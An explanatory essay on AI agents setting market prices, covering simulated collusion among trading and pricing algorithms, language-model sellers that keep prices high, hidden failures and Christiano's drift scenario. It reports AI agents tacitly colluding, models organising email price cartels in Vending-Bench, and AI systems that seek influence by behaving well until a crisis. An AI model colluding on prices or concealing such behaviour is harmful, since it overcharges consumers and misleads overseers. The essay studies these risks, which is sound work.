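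This works only if the price is informative enough to reveal cheating. In the example, the price rises from 105 to 106.9 when one trader cheats. If noise traders often move the price by 5 in either direction, the other traders can't tell whether cheating caused that rise. Algorithms can therefore learn this kind of collusion most easily in markets where prices normally track value well.

In noisier markets, the algorithms collude by mistake. An aggressive order sometimes does badly because noise traders pushed the price the same way. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If an aggressive order does unusually well, the algorithm repeats it, and the new results soon bring the estimate back down. Only the overly pessimistic estimates last, like those of the lender that stopped lending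 to florists after three early defaults. Dou and colleagues call the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Either way, the price reflects less of what the informed traders know. Dou and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that price informativeness (how closely a price tracks the value it is supposed to reflect) and liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) could both decline.

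Market-making algorithms may also keep information out of prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition should allow. If a market maker sells at 101 and buys at 99, a trader who knows the share is worth 100.5 can't profit from that knowledge, so the price doesn't come to reflect it.

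Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these algorithms don't have. He has a point about the word, and the distinction may matter to a court, but a price that stops at 105 is just as misleading whether or not we call the cause collusion.

A more serious limitation is that these results all come from simulations with a few traders. In the four-trader example, a fifth trader with the same information could buy at 105 and push the price closer to 110. Such collusion therefore matters most where only a few firms have the information. Algorithms that sell goods may learn to keep their prices high in a similar way.

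### Prices that people can't interpret

Even if AI traders use all their information, other people still have to infer it from the price. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that this could become much harder. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, wrote the paper for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

Suppose a carmaker's share price rises from 100 to 104. If an investor knows that traders usually add 2 to the price for every extra 10,000 cars they expect the company to sell, she can infer that they expect it to sell 20,000 more. Now suppose AI agents set the price. They might be responding to expected sales, to each other's orders, or to some pattern that people have no word for. The agents may have excellent information, but the investor can't infer it from the price.

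Brunnermeier calls the underlying problem asymmetric understanding. AI agents have learned from so much human writing that they can often predict what people will do, but people can't translate the agents' decision rules into terms they understand. Asking an agent to explain itself may help, but the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what produced the trade. The problem is worse in a market because many agents react to each other and keep changing their strategies.

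We often rely on things we can't explain. Brunnermeier gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But aspirin's effects are stable, while an AI trader might change its behaviour in response to the people studying it.

He expects further problems if prices become hard to interpret. Investors who don't know why a price has fallen will hesitate to buy, so the price could fall further. Some people may stop trading. Central banks would learn less about the economy from market prices.

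His main proposal is to split markets into separate venues, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. This would make trading less efficient in normal times, because fewer buyers and sellers would meet in each venue. But people would keep their trading skills and could continue trading if the AI venue failed. Regulators could also threaten more credibly to shut down AI trading, because in a single market a shutdown would remove most of the firms that stand ready to buy and sell.

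Brunnermeier says all of this is a speculative scenario. He concentrates on extreme cases so that regulators can prepare for them, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. He doesn't measure whether prices have become harder to interpret, and he lists tests of market efficiency among the research still to do.

The argument is weaker for assets that settle quickly. If a prediction market's price is 0.7 on a thousand questions and about 700 of the answers are Yes, its prices are reliable whether or not anyone understands how the traders reached them. This check doesn't help much with shares, whose true value may not become clear for many years. A good record could also mislead people if the agents later changed their behaviour.

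A separate venue also wouldn't necessarily produce independent prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that European regulators reviewed periodic auctions, in which a venue collects orders and trades them together at intervals, and found that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders to prices set elsewhere. If people in Brunnermeier's slow venue copied prices from the AI venue, they would have somewhere to trade in an emergency but no independent estimate of what assets were worth.

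Brunnermeier's suggestions for making collusion harder also include periodic auctions, because algorithms would find it more difficult to see who had stopped colluding and respond quickly. But prices can't reflect news that arrives between auctions until the next one. Aldridge cites a study of Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Prices became noticeably more efficient for small and medium-sized companies, but only marginally more efficient for large ones.

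### The evidence that algorithms improve prices

Algorithms have been trading for decades, and much of the evidence from real markets is favourable. Aldridge reports that a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quoted prices more informative. In 2014 Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. These traders worsened but did not start the crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within minutes.

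These studies show that algorithms help existing information reach the price, but not whether they encourage anyone to find new information. Galanis cites a 2018 study by Weller, who found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much research traders do. The earlier example shows why this could happen. Research costs 4 a share, so it is worthwhile until the price has risen from 100 to 106. If fast algorithms detect the researchers' orders and take half of their gains, research stops being worthwhile at 102. The algorithms make the price respond faster, but it ends up further from 110.

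Some experiments with language models are also encouraging. In a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues, which Galanis describes, AI traders kept prices close to an asset's true value in a type of experiment where human traders regularly create bubbles. A 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues, however, found more varied behaviour, including bubbles. Brunnermeier cites research by Anand and colleagues in which language models coordinated less than Q-learning algorithms, so the collusion that Dou and colleagues found may not extend to language models.

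Every trader in Galanis's markets was an AI agent, and the April teams got the right answer in all 144 medium-difficulty markets. The experiments therefore don't support the general claim in Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* (2026) that markets stop working as they should when algorithms are on both sides of a trade.

Markets may not need clever traders. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder had computer programs bid at random, with a rule against trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. But each program was given its own value for the goods and bid independently of the others. The experiment shows that good trading rules can make up for a lot of poor decisions by traders, but not that they can correct a mistake all the traders share.

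Diversity among traders is a more direct protection. In Galanis's January markets, teams whose members differed more in capability had smaller errors in the worst-performing markets, though the typical market was no more accurate. Brunnermeier suggests that regulators could require traders to use different kinds of AI systems.

Suppose 1,000 traders use ten different models, and everyone using the same model makes the same error. If the ten models' errors are unrelated, the market has the equivalent of ten independent traders. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the developers trained the models on similar data, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.8 independent traders (10 ÷ 5.5). Buying models from ten different companies therefore isn't enough by itself to make traders' errors independent.

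### Selling to someone with a different opinion

Independent buyers can quickly expose a bad valuation, as happened to the property website Zillow in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business used an algorithm to help set prices for homes, bought them directly from owners, did minor repairs and tried to resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to get back. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

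The algorithm wasn't the only cause of the losses, since newspapers later reported that managers had deliberately raised Zillow's offers earlier that year to buy more homes. The write-down was also an estimate, and Zillow later said that it had sold the remaining homes on better terms than it had expected. But market prices still worked as an error signal, because Zillow had to sell each house to someone else, and most of those buyers didn't care what its algorithm had calculated the house was worth to Zillow. The buyers weren't completely independent, since Zillow publishes estimates of what most American homes are worth and some buyers had presumably seen them.

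Now suppose that the buyers use the same model. The model values a house at $320,000, but families who visit it would pay only $300,000. A company that follows the model buys the house for $310,000. If it has to sell to a family, it loses $10,000 before costs. If it can sell to an investment fund that uses the same model, it might get $320,000 and record a $10,000 profit. The fund has paid in cash, but the price is based on the same mistaken valuation.

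This can happen even if most buyers don't use the model. In an auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, so two funds that both value the house at $320,000 can push the price to that level no matter how many families drop out at $300,000. The resale would then look like independent confirmation. Using one AI system to check another that shares its blind spots creates much the same problem.

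The house's rent can still provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's valuation. If the fund expected $19,200 a year in rent, a 6% return on the purchase price, but tenants will pay only $18,000, it earns about 5.6%. The fund will notice the missing $1,200 within a year, though it may blame a weak rental market. If it borrowed heavily to buy hundreds of such houses, the shortfall could eventually leave it unable to pay its lenders.

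Other assets provide this kind of evidence more slowly or not at all. A bond's issuer has to repay its holders on a fixed date, so a pricing error that every model shares can't last past that date. A share has no such date, and a company can go for decades without paying a dividend. A gold bar never pays its owner anything, so the only test of its price is what the next buyer will pay.

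## Do product prices still reflect costs when AI agents set them?

Unlike a share, a bottle of water has a production cost that we can compare with its price. If sellers compete, the price stays fairly close to the cost. A buyer can then see roughly what her purchase uses up, and a company that could supply the water more cheaply can see that it would make a profit. If water becomes scarce, the price rises above cost, as in Hayek's example of tin.

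Sellers that stop competing can also push the price above cost. The buyer then sees the same high price that a shortage would cause, but there is no shortage for her to respond to.

### What a high price hides

Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses a simulated market that the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues adopted in 2020. Each seller pays $1 for every unit it sells. Its appeal to buyers depends on its price:

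appeal = e^(4 × (2 − price))

A seller's share of potential buyers is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all sellers plus 1, where the 1 represents buying nothing. If two sellers both charge $1.80, each has an appeal of 2.23 and gets 2.23 ÷ 5.45, or 41%, of potential buyers. The other 18% buy nothing.

The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in the current round by changing only its own price. It is above cost here because some buyers prefer one seller's product even if it's slightly dearer. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of all the sellers would choose. With two sellers, the formula gives these results:

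| | Competitive | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price if a unit costs $1.00 | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| Price if a unit costs $1.10 | $1.56 | $1.95 |
| Potential buyers who go without (at a cost of $1.00) | 6% | 27% |

When the cost rises by 10 cents, the competitive price rises by 9 cents and the monopoly price by only 3. The monopoly price is too high, and it also responds less to changes in cost. The size of this effect depends on how demand responds to price. With a straight-line demand curve, for example, a monopolist would pass on half of the increase.

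About 21 in every 100 potential buyers would buy at the competitive price but don't buy at the monopoly price. These people don't appear in any seller's accounts.

### Learning to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues had each seller use Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method that produced collusion among simulated share traders. The situations in each seller's table were the possible combinations of prices in the previous round.

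The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and then both returned to the high price, as Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises the result. A simplified example, with profits per 100 potential buyers, shows why a cut doesn't pay:

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
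| 1 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $32.7 | $32.7 |
| 2 (A cuts) | $1.60 | $1.80 | $36.3 | $21.8 |
| 3 (B responds) | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| 4 (both return) | $1.80 | $1.80 | $32.7 | $32.7 |

A gains about $4 in round 2 and loses about $10 in round 3. In the actual simulations, the punishment fades over several rounds.

Neither algorithm needs to represent an agreement. A's estimate for a price of $1.60 includes the immediate profit and the value of the situation that follows. If B usually responds by cutting its own price, that situation is worth less, so A's estimate falls and A stops choosing $1.60.

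Economists disagree about how much of this is real coordination. Lee cites research suggesting that some high prices arise because the algorithms stop experimenting too early, as the lender did with florists. Q-learning is also slow. Researchers who follow Calvano's method treat training as finished only when an algorithm's choices haven't changed for 100,000 rounds, which would take 274 years in a shop that changed its prices once a day. A company could train the algorithm in a simulation first, but this would work only if the simulation resembled its real market.

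### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The copies couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was an AI system.

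Fish and colleagues compared two instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. The first repeated that the goal was long-run profit, and the second pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The average price was about $1.69 with the second instruction. The first led to higher prices and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, GPT-4 already answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed its prices without giving it new information. In February 2026, the newer GPT-5.2 charged about $1.79 under the first instruction.

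The models wrote plans for the next round, and some mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these plans mattered, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced the plan with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents.

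There is less evidence that the models punished price cuts. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower in a round, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower under the first instruction and 0.2 cents lower under the second. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price from $1.80 to $1.70 for one round would gain about $2.80 per 100 potential buyers and lose only about $1 from the stronger of these responses. A larger cut might have provoked a larger response, but the models seem to have given the risk of a price war more weight than their rivals' behaviour justified.

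A shopkeeper who uses such a model may not know that this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it wouldn't.

### More sellers, and different ones

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. They did ten runs for each number of sellers, ending each run once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

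| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average final price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Final price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Never | $1.51 (the lowest of the five) | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion broke down with five sellers, and report a price only 3% above the competitive level. But they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The last two columns correct for this using the demand formula. With five sellers, prices never settled, but even the cheapest seller charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers.

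The number of rounds before prices settle is also a poor measure of collusion, because prices can settle together at any level. Two sellers told to consider only the current round settled at the competitive price after 159 rounds.

Differences between two sellers often reduced the price. The price was 22% above the competitive level when both sellers valued future profits and had access to each other's past prices. The gap fell to 10% if one seller valued only the current round's profit, and to 7% if one had no access to its rival's past prices. A language model competing against a Q-learning algorithm charged 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek barely changed the price, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

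These effects depend on the model. With GPT-5-mini, prices were 57% above the competitive level when the sellers were alike, and still 42% above it when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices. Telling the sellers not to collude brought prices almost down to cost, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to add that instruction.

Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four AI companies with its reasoning kept to a minimum. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

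| Sellers | Average price | Runs with near-monopoly profits |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 3 of 20 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The market with one of each model came close to the competitive price, but its difference from single-model markets isn't statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. Buying pricing tools from different companies is therefore not a reliable safeguard against collusion, just as using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that traders' errors are independent.

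Some of the prices were bad even for the sellers. Gemini always opened at $3.00, and in four runs all four copies stayed there, each earning less than half of its competitive profit. In their notes, the copies described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to $2.00 for one round would have earned about 14 times as much. One experiment would have exposed the error, but the sellers had stopped experimenting. Buyers in such a market would see a price that reflects the number the model happened to start with rather than cost or scarcity.

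### Cartels by email

The sellers in all of these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, the models can also email each other. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel by email with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, according to the business magazine Inc. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!"

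Later models have varied in how often they form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in a different set of business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and the newer Fable 5 in 9 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains part of the difference.

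Cartels can collapse when a member cheats, but this doesn't necessarily bring the price back to cost. In a July 2026 run that Reece (2026) describes, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. It then charged $2.14. This gave it an advantage over the other sellers but initially saved customers only one cent per drink.

Investigators can find an agreement made by email, but when two models independently avoid undercutting each other, the only evidence is their prices and any private notes their owners keep.

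### Petrol stations and landlords

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms began to spread in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) compared places with two competing stations. According to Lee, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. A margin is the retail price minus the station's own cost, so higher oil prices can't easily explain the rise. If the software had only helped each station understand its customers better, margins should have risen even with one adopter.

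Stations choose when to adopt software, so something else may have changed at the same time. These algorithms were also not language models. Software can also raise prices without coordination between two algorithms. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology.

The broader evidence on AI pricing is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other companies. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could lower costs or a better sense of which customers will pay more.

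RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it over the software's use of confidential information from competing landlords. A settlement, which the department published for comment in 2026, targeted this practice and ended the case without a court ruling on how much the software had raised rents.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on access to data as support for the government's approach, but the comparison is loose. In their experiment, one seller lost access to its rival's past prices, which shoppers in an ordinary market can usually see, whereas the RealPage case concerned information that was not public.

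### When AI agents do the shopping

Prices also depend on buyers, and AI agents may increasingly choose what people buy. They could make markets more competitive, since an agent can easily compare hundreds of sellers. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistaken choices lead sellers to lower their prices, and buyers can end up better off overall despite the mistakes. This could happen, for instance, if agents were less willing than their owners to pay a high price.

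The danger is that sales stop showing what people want. Suppose 100 people each need a kettle, and half would prefer kettle A and half kettle B. Their agents choose correctly 70 times out of 100 and otherwise make one of two mistakes:

- If the other 30 agents choose at random, each kettle sells 50 on average.
- If the other 30 always choose the first kettle in the list, and that is A, then A sells 65 and B sells 35.

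In both cases, about 15 people get the wrong kettle. With random mistakes, the sales figures still show that the kettles are equally popular. With the shared bias, A's maker has a reason to raise its price, and B's maker has a reason to cut production. Few customers will return a kettle that boils water, so neither company is likely to learn that the sales were misleading.

Sellers and shopping platforms can learn to exploit such a bias. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulations by Affonso in which they did so without any agreement, and consumers were worse off. For example, a platform could sell the first place in the list, and the kettle maker that bought it could raise its price to recover the money.

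When AI agents do both the buying and the selling, even falling prices can mislead. In Erlei and Meub's simulated market for expert services, prices fell and sales held steady while selfish sellers undertreated most big problems. An observer who saw only the prices and sales would have thought the market was working well.

### What a cost figure or a new seller would expose

An outside measure of cost can expose collusion among sellers, but comparing price and cost once is rarely enough. In the simulated market, a price 47% above cost is competitive and one 80% above is not, but an investigator who didn't know the demand formula couldn't tell which was which. Changes are more informative. An investigator has reason to look further if the pump price of petrol hardly moves when the wholesale price falls, or if margins rise only in towns where every station has new software.

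Comparing prices with costs works less well for rents. A flat built decades ago costs little to keep available, and its rent may be far above that cost because the city has too few flats. Comparing its rent with those of landlords who don't use the pricing software would help, but they may also raise their rents when their neighbours do. A retailer's costs can also be inflated. If its wholesalers use AI agents that have stopped undercutting each other, the retailer may charge far too much and still have a normal margin.

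A new seller provides a stronger test because it risks its own money. Suppose two sellers charge $1.80 and a third enters at $1.60. If the others keep their prices, the entrant earns about $29 per 100 potential buyers in each round. If they cut them and all three end up at the competitive price of $1.37, it earns about $12. An entrant with fixed costs of $20 a round would stay out if it expected a price war, even though the current price was too high.

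A new seller might also enter the market and keep prices high along with the existing sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were higher with three sellers than with two. An entrant is most likely to bring the price down if it has lower costs or sets prices differently, and if buyers notice its offer.

Shopping agents that share a bias might not notice it. A company could enter the market with a better kettle at a lower price, appear at the bottom of every agent's list and close within a year. Someone reviewing its accounts would see that the kettle was cheap to make, but might conclude from the sales that nobody wanted it.

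## Can failures stay invisible indefinitely?

When the maker of the better kettle closes, its lenders have to write off what it owed them, which makes their loss visible. Shoppers also lose, because they keep paying more for a worse kettle. But they don't know it and nobody owes them anything, so their loss could continue for as long as people buy kettles.

This suggests that some failures in AI-run work might never be discovered, which is a much stronger claim than that discovery is slow. Horizon's errors did reach a decisive court ruling, though it took twenty years. A failure stays invisible indefinitely only if there is a real chance that nobody able to correct it will ever learn of it. A failure that people notice but can't do anything about isn't invisible, though the result may be just as bad.

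### Losses with and without a claimant

Suppose an AI system prices ten-year warranties on washing machines. The company sells 10,000 a year at $50 each, but repairs will cost an average of $80 per warranty, mostly after the fifth year. The company loses $300,000 on each year's sales without knowing it, and after five years the hidden loss is $1.5 million. This is a stock loss, a hidden loss that accumulates as an unpaid claim. The customers hold the claims, and they will ask for repairs when their machines break, whether or not anyone has reviewed the pricing.

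The same company uses another AI system to choose 30 seasonal workers a year. The system turns away applicants who would each have earned the company $10,000 more than the people it hires, which also costs $300,000 a year. This is a flow loss, a loss of value in each period that leaves no claim behind. After 50 years the company has missed out on $15 million, but it owes nobody that money, and the mistake is no easier to see than it was in the first year.

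A flow loss can therefore stay hidden indefinitely, while a stock loss normally can't. Stock losses have two exceptions, the first being that a growing organisation may be able to carry a hidden loss for a very long time. Suppose a bank reports assets of 1,000 but 100 of them don't exist. If the missing amount grows by 8% a year and the bank by 3%, the missing amount reaches a quarter of reported assets in about 19 years. If it grows by only 2% while the bank still grows by 3%, it shrinks as a share of the bank every year, and new deposits can cover withdrawals for as long as the growth lasts. But the bank would have to keep growing and never face a run, so few stock losses are likely to stay hidden forever this way.

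The other exception is more common. A claim exposes an error only if the person who holds it knows they have it. If an AI billing system overcharges customers by $2 a month, each may have a legal right to a refund, but a customer who doesn't notice before the legal time limit loses that right, and the company's debt to her disappears unpaid.

Some flow losses also end because they use up something people need. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor that keeps students happy by handing them answers instead of making them struggle. Satisfaction scores rise while the students' ability falls. No student can demand the learning she missed, but if an employer later needs people who can do the work without the tutor, it won't be able to hire any.

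### A simple model of discovery

Nothing forces a pure flow loss into the open, but an auditor, a journalist or a new employee may come across it. A simple model shows when such discoveries would eventually expose every failure. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

Suppose people discover hidden failures at a rate of 20% a year. If 1,000 failures are hidden, people find about 17 in the first month and slightly fewer in each later month, because fewer remain. The share still hidden after a given time is

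share still hidden = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718 and H is the discovery rate added up over the whole period. At a constant 20%, H is 0.2 × 10 = 2 after ten years, so about 14% of the failures are still hidden. H keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero and no failure stays hidden for ever.

Now suppose that the rate starts at 20% but itself decays at 20% a year. After t years,

H = (0.2 ÷ 0.2) × (1 − e^(−0.2t))

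This never exceeds 1, so at least e^(−1) of the failures, or about 37%, are never found. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rate falls in much the same way, but towards 1% a year instead of zero.

| Years since the failures began | Still hidden at a constant 20% | Still hidden if the rate decays towards zero | Still hidden if the rate decays towards 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 53% | 52% |
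| 10 | 14% | 42% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | Almost none | 37% | 14% |
| For ever | None | 37% | None |

If the chance of discovering a failure each year never falls below some fixed level, however small, the failure will eventually be discovered. But discovery may take centuries, which would be too late to help the people the failure harmed.

When the rate does decay towards zero, the share that people never find depends on how the starting rate compares with the speed of decay:

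share never found = e^(−starting rate ÷ decay rate)

With a starting rate of 20% and a decay of only 4% a year, less than 1% of failures would escape for ever.

The average discovery rate can also fall without any particular failure becoming harder to find. Suppose people find half of all failures at a rate of 40% a year and can never find the other half. The average rate starts at 20%, but after five years it is only about 5%, because most of the failures still hidden are ones nobody can find.

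### What would make discovery less likely

Lost expertise could produce exactly this kind of decay. Catalini and colleagues describe how a society's stock of expertise changes over time:

change in expertise = δ × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × expertise

Here δ measures how well training works, γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of study relative to practice, and d is the share of expertise that people lose each year. Study and practice are multiplied together, so if AI takes over all the practical work, more study can't produce new experts. The existing stock of expertise then shrinks at the rate d. If the chance of discovering a failure is proportional to that stock, that chance shrinks at the same rate.

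But a decay of 20% a year would mean losing half of all expertise in about three and a half years, which seems far too fast for a profession whose members work for decades. If expertise decayed at 4% a year and people initially found failures at a rate of 20% a year, very few failures would stay hidden permanently. If the initial rate were 2%, about 61% would never be found. So lost expertise mainly threatens the discovery of failures that were already hard to find. Catalini and colleagues also expect practice in realistic simulations to replace some of the lost experience.

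Lost records can have a more abrupt effect. Suppose people find failures at a rate of 20% a year, but need logs that the company deletes after two years. They would then never find about 67% of the failures, even if everyone's skills stayed the same.

Failures also become harder to recognise when nobody does the work without AI. If half of a country's hospitals use an AI system to plan treatment, researchers can compare their patients with those of the other half. They lose that comparison when the last hospital adopts the system. The same problem exists on a larger scale. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that we often have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or government serves people.

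Companies may not notice that failures are becoming less likely to be discovered, because they could be checking more work than ever. Catalini and colleagues expect a company to choose the cheaper of a human check and an AI check, and AI checks get cheaper as computing does. The share of work that counts as checked then rises, but the AI checker misses errors that it shares with the system it is checking.

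The discovery rate can also rise. DNA tests exposed decades-old mistakes in hair comparison, and AI systems may soon be able to reread millions of old case files cheaply. A failure that nobody can find today could be easy to find in 2040 if someone has kept the evidence and wants to look. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims that a particular failure will stay hidden for ever.

### Pursuing what we can measure

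In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a whole society could drift into failures of this kind. His scenario assumes that developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend.

An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can measure which messages work. It can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Christiano expected AI to make organisations much better at pursuing goals they can measure, and expected these goals to gradually diverge from what people care about. For example, a company might maximise profit by manipulating its customers.

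People would correct the worst cases at first. As the economy became more complicated, they would have to hand the corrections to AI systems as well, and those systems would again pursue something measurable. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the problem.

This is close to the claim that failures can stay invisible indefinitely, but Christiano didn't expect the quiet period to last. In the second part of his scenario, some AI systems seek influence, behave well while it helps them, and then fail together during a crisis such as a war. He later said that the quiet period might look brief to an outsider, and that he thought people would probably solve the underlying problem. Another researcher doubted that the quiet period would be stable, arguing that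 people whose AI systems still mostly did what they wanted would use them to repair the damage, and that people who could no longer do so would soon lose control completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a mathematical model in 2020 that makes part of this argument precise. The philosopher Sven Neth explains the model and criticises some of its assumptions in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

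The model describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The true value of the world depends on all of them, but an AI system maximises a proxy that counts only some. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles at the highest proxy score it can reach, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of those features were any higher, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and get a better score.

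Neth gives a numerical example with two features, which could describe an AI-run helpline. Let x be the speed of its answers and y their quality. The true value is x + y, but the company measures only speed. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The helpline starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses only 16 of its budget of 20. The table shows what happens if it keeps raising speed and spends the rest on quality.

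| Speed (measured) | Quality (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, increasing speed does no harm because the helpline has resources to spare. After the second row, each gain in speed lowers quality by more than the gain is worth.

The process stops at the last row without a crash. The helpline could indefinitely provide a service worth 4.25 instead of 6.64, a loss of 2.39 in every period. But the model doesn't show that this loss would be invisible, because it contains no callers, and real callers might well notice that the fast answers were useless.

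Neth also shows that pursuing the proxy doesn't always make things worse. If the helpline starts at x = 2 and y = 2, its true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Quality can't fall below zero, so the company can sacrifice only so much of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the damage can become arbitrarily large, but only if the unmeasured features can fall far enough. They also relied on a technical condition that rules out any limit to how bad things can get, and Neth finds that condition implausible.

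He proposes a simpler condition. If some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's, then pursuing the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than we are now. The condition seems to hold for a helpline that already gives decent advice. But the decline could take a long time, since the theorem sets no time limit, and the company might change its target first.

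### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

An early critic of Christiano's scenario argued that people have usually noticed such problems and stopped. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He used it to plan his own diet, and the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. On this view, people try a new tool on everything, find out where it works and stop using it elsewhere. Computers, for example, didn't make people stop caring about love or justice, which computers can't calculate.

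One reply was that the scenario has no historical precedent, because AI would be responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. This is a good reason to expect more damage if something goes wrong, but it doesn't explain why people would fail to notice.

Dantzig could see that the vinegar diet was absurd before he drank anything, and he was the person who would have had to drink it. The historical argument is convincing where the user can recognise a bad answer or soon suffers from it. It is much weaker for a benefits system, where a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal and the official who relies on the system doesn't go without the money.

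The critic also noted that companies already used machine learning widely by the end of 2019, without clear signs of the predicted drift. A defender of the scenario cited complaints about unfair algorithms as an early sign, since nobody can fully measure fairness. Neither point settles much. A lack of visible failures is weak evidence against invisible ones, but a theory can't be tested if its supporters count that lack as confirmation.

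The claim makes at least one testable prediction. If many errors stay hidden because nobody challenges them, a review of unchallenged decisions should find far more errors than ordinary monitoring did. Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings found far more, but the system it reviewed was conventional software, and one bad system can't show how common the problem is.

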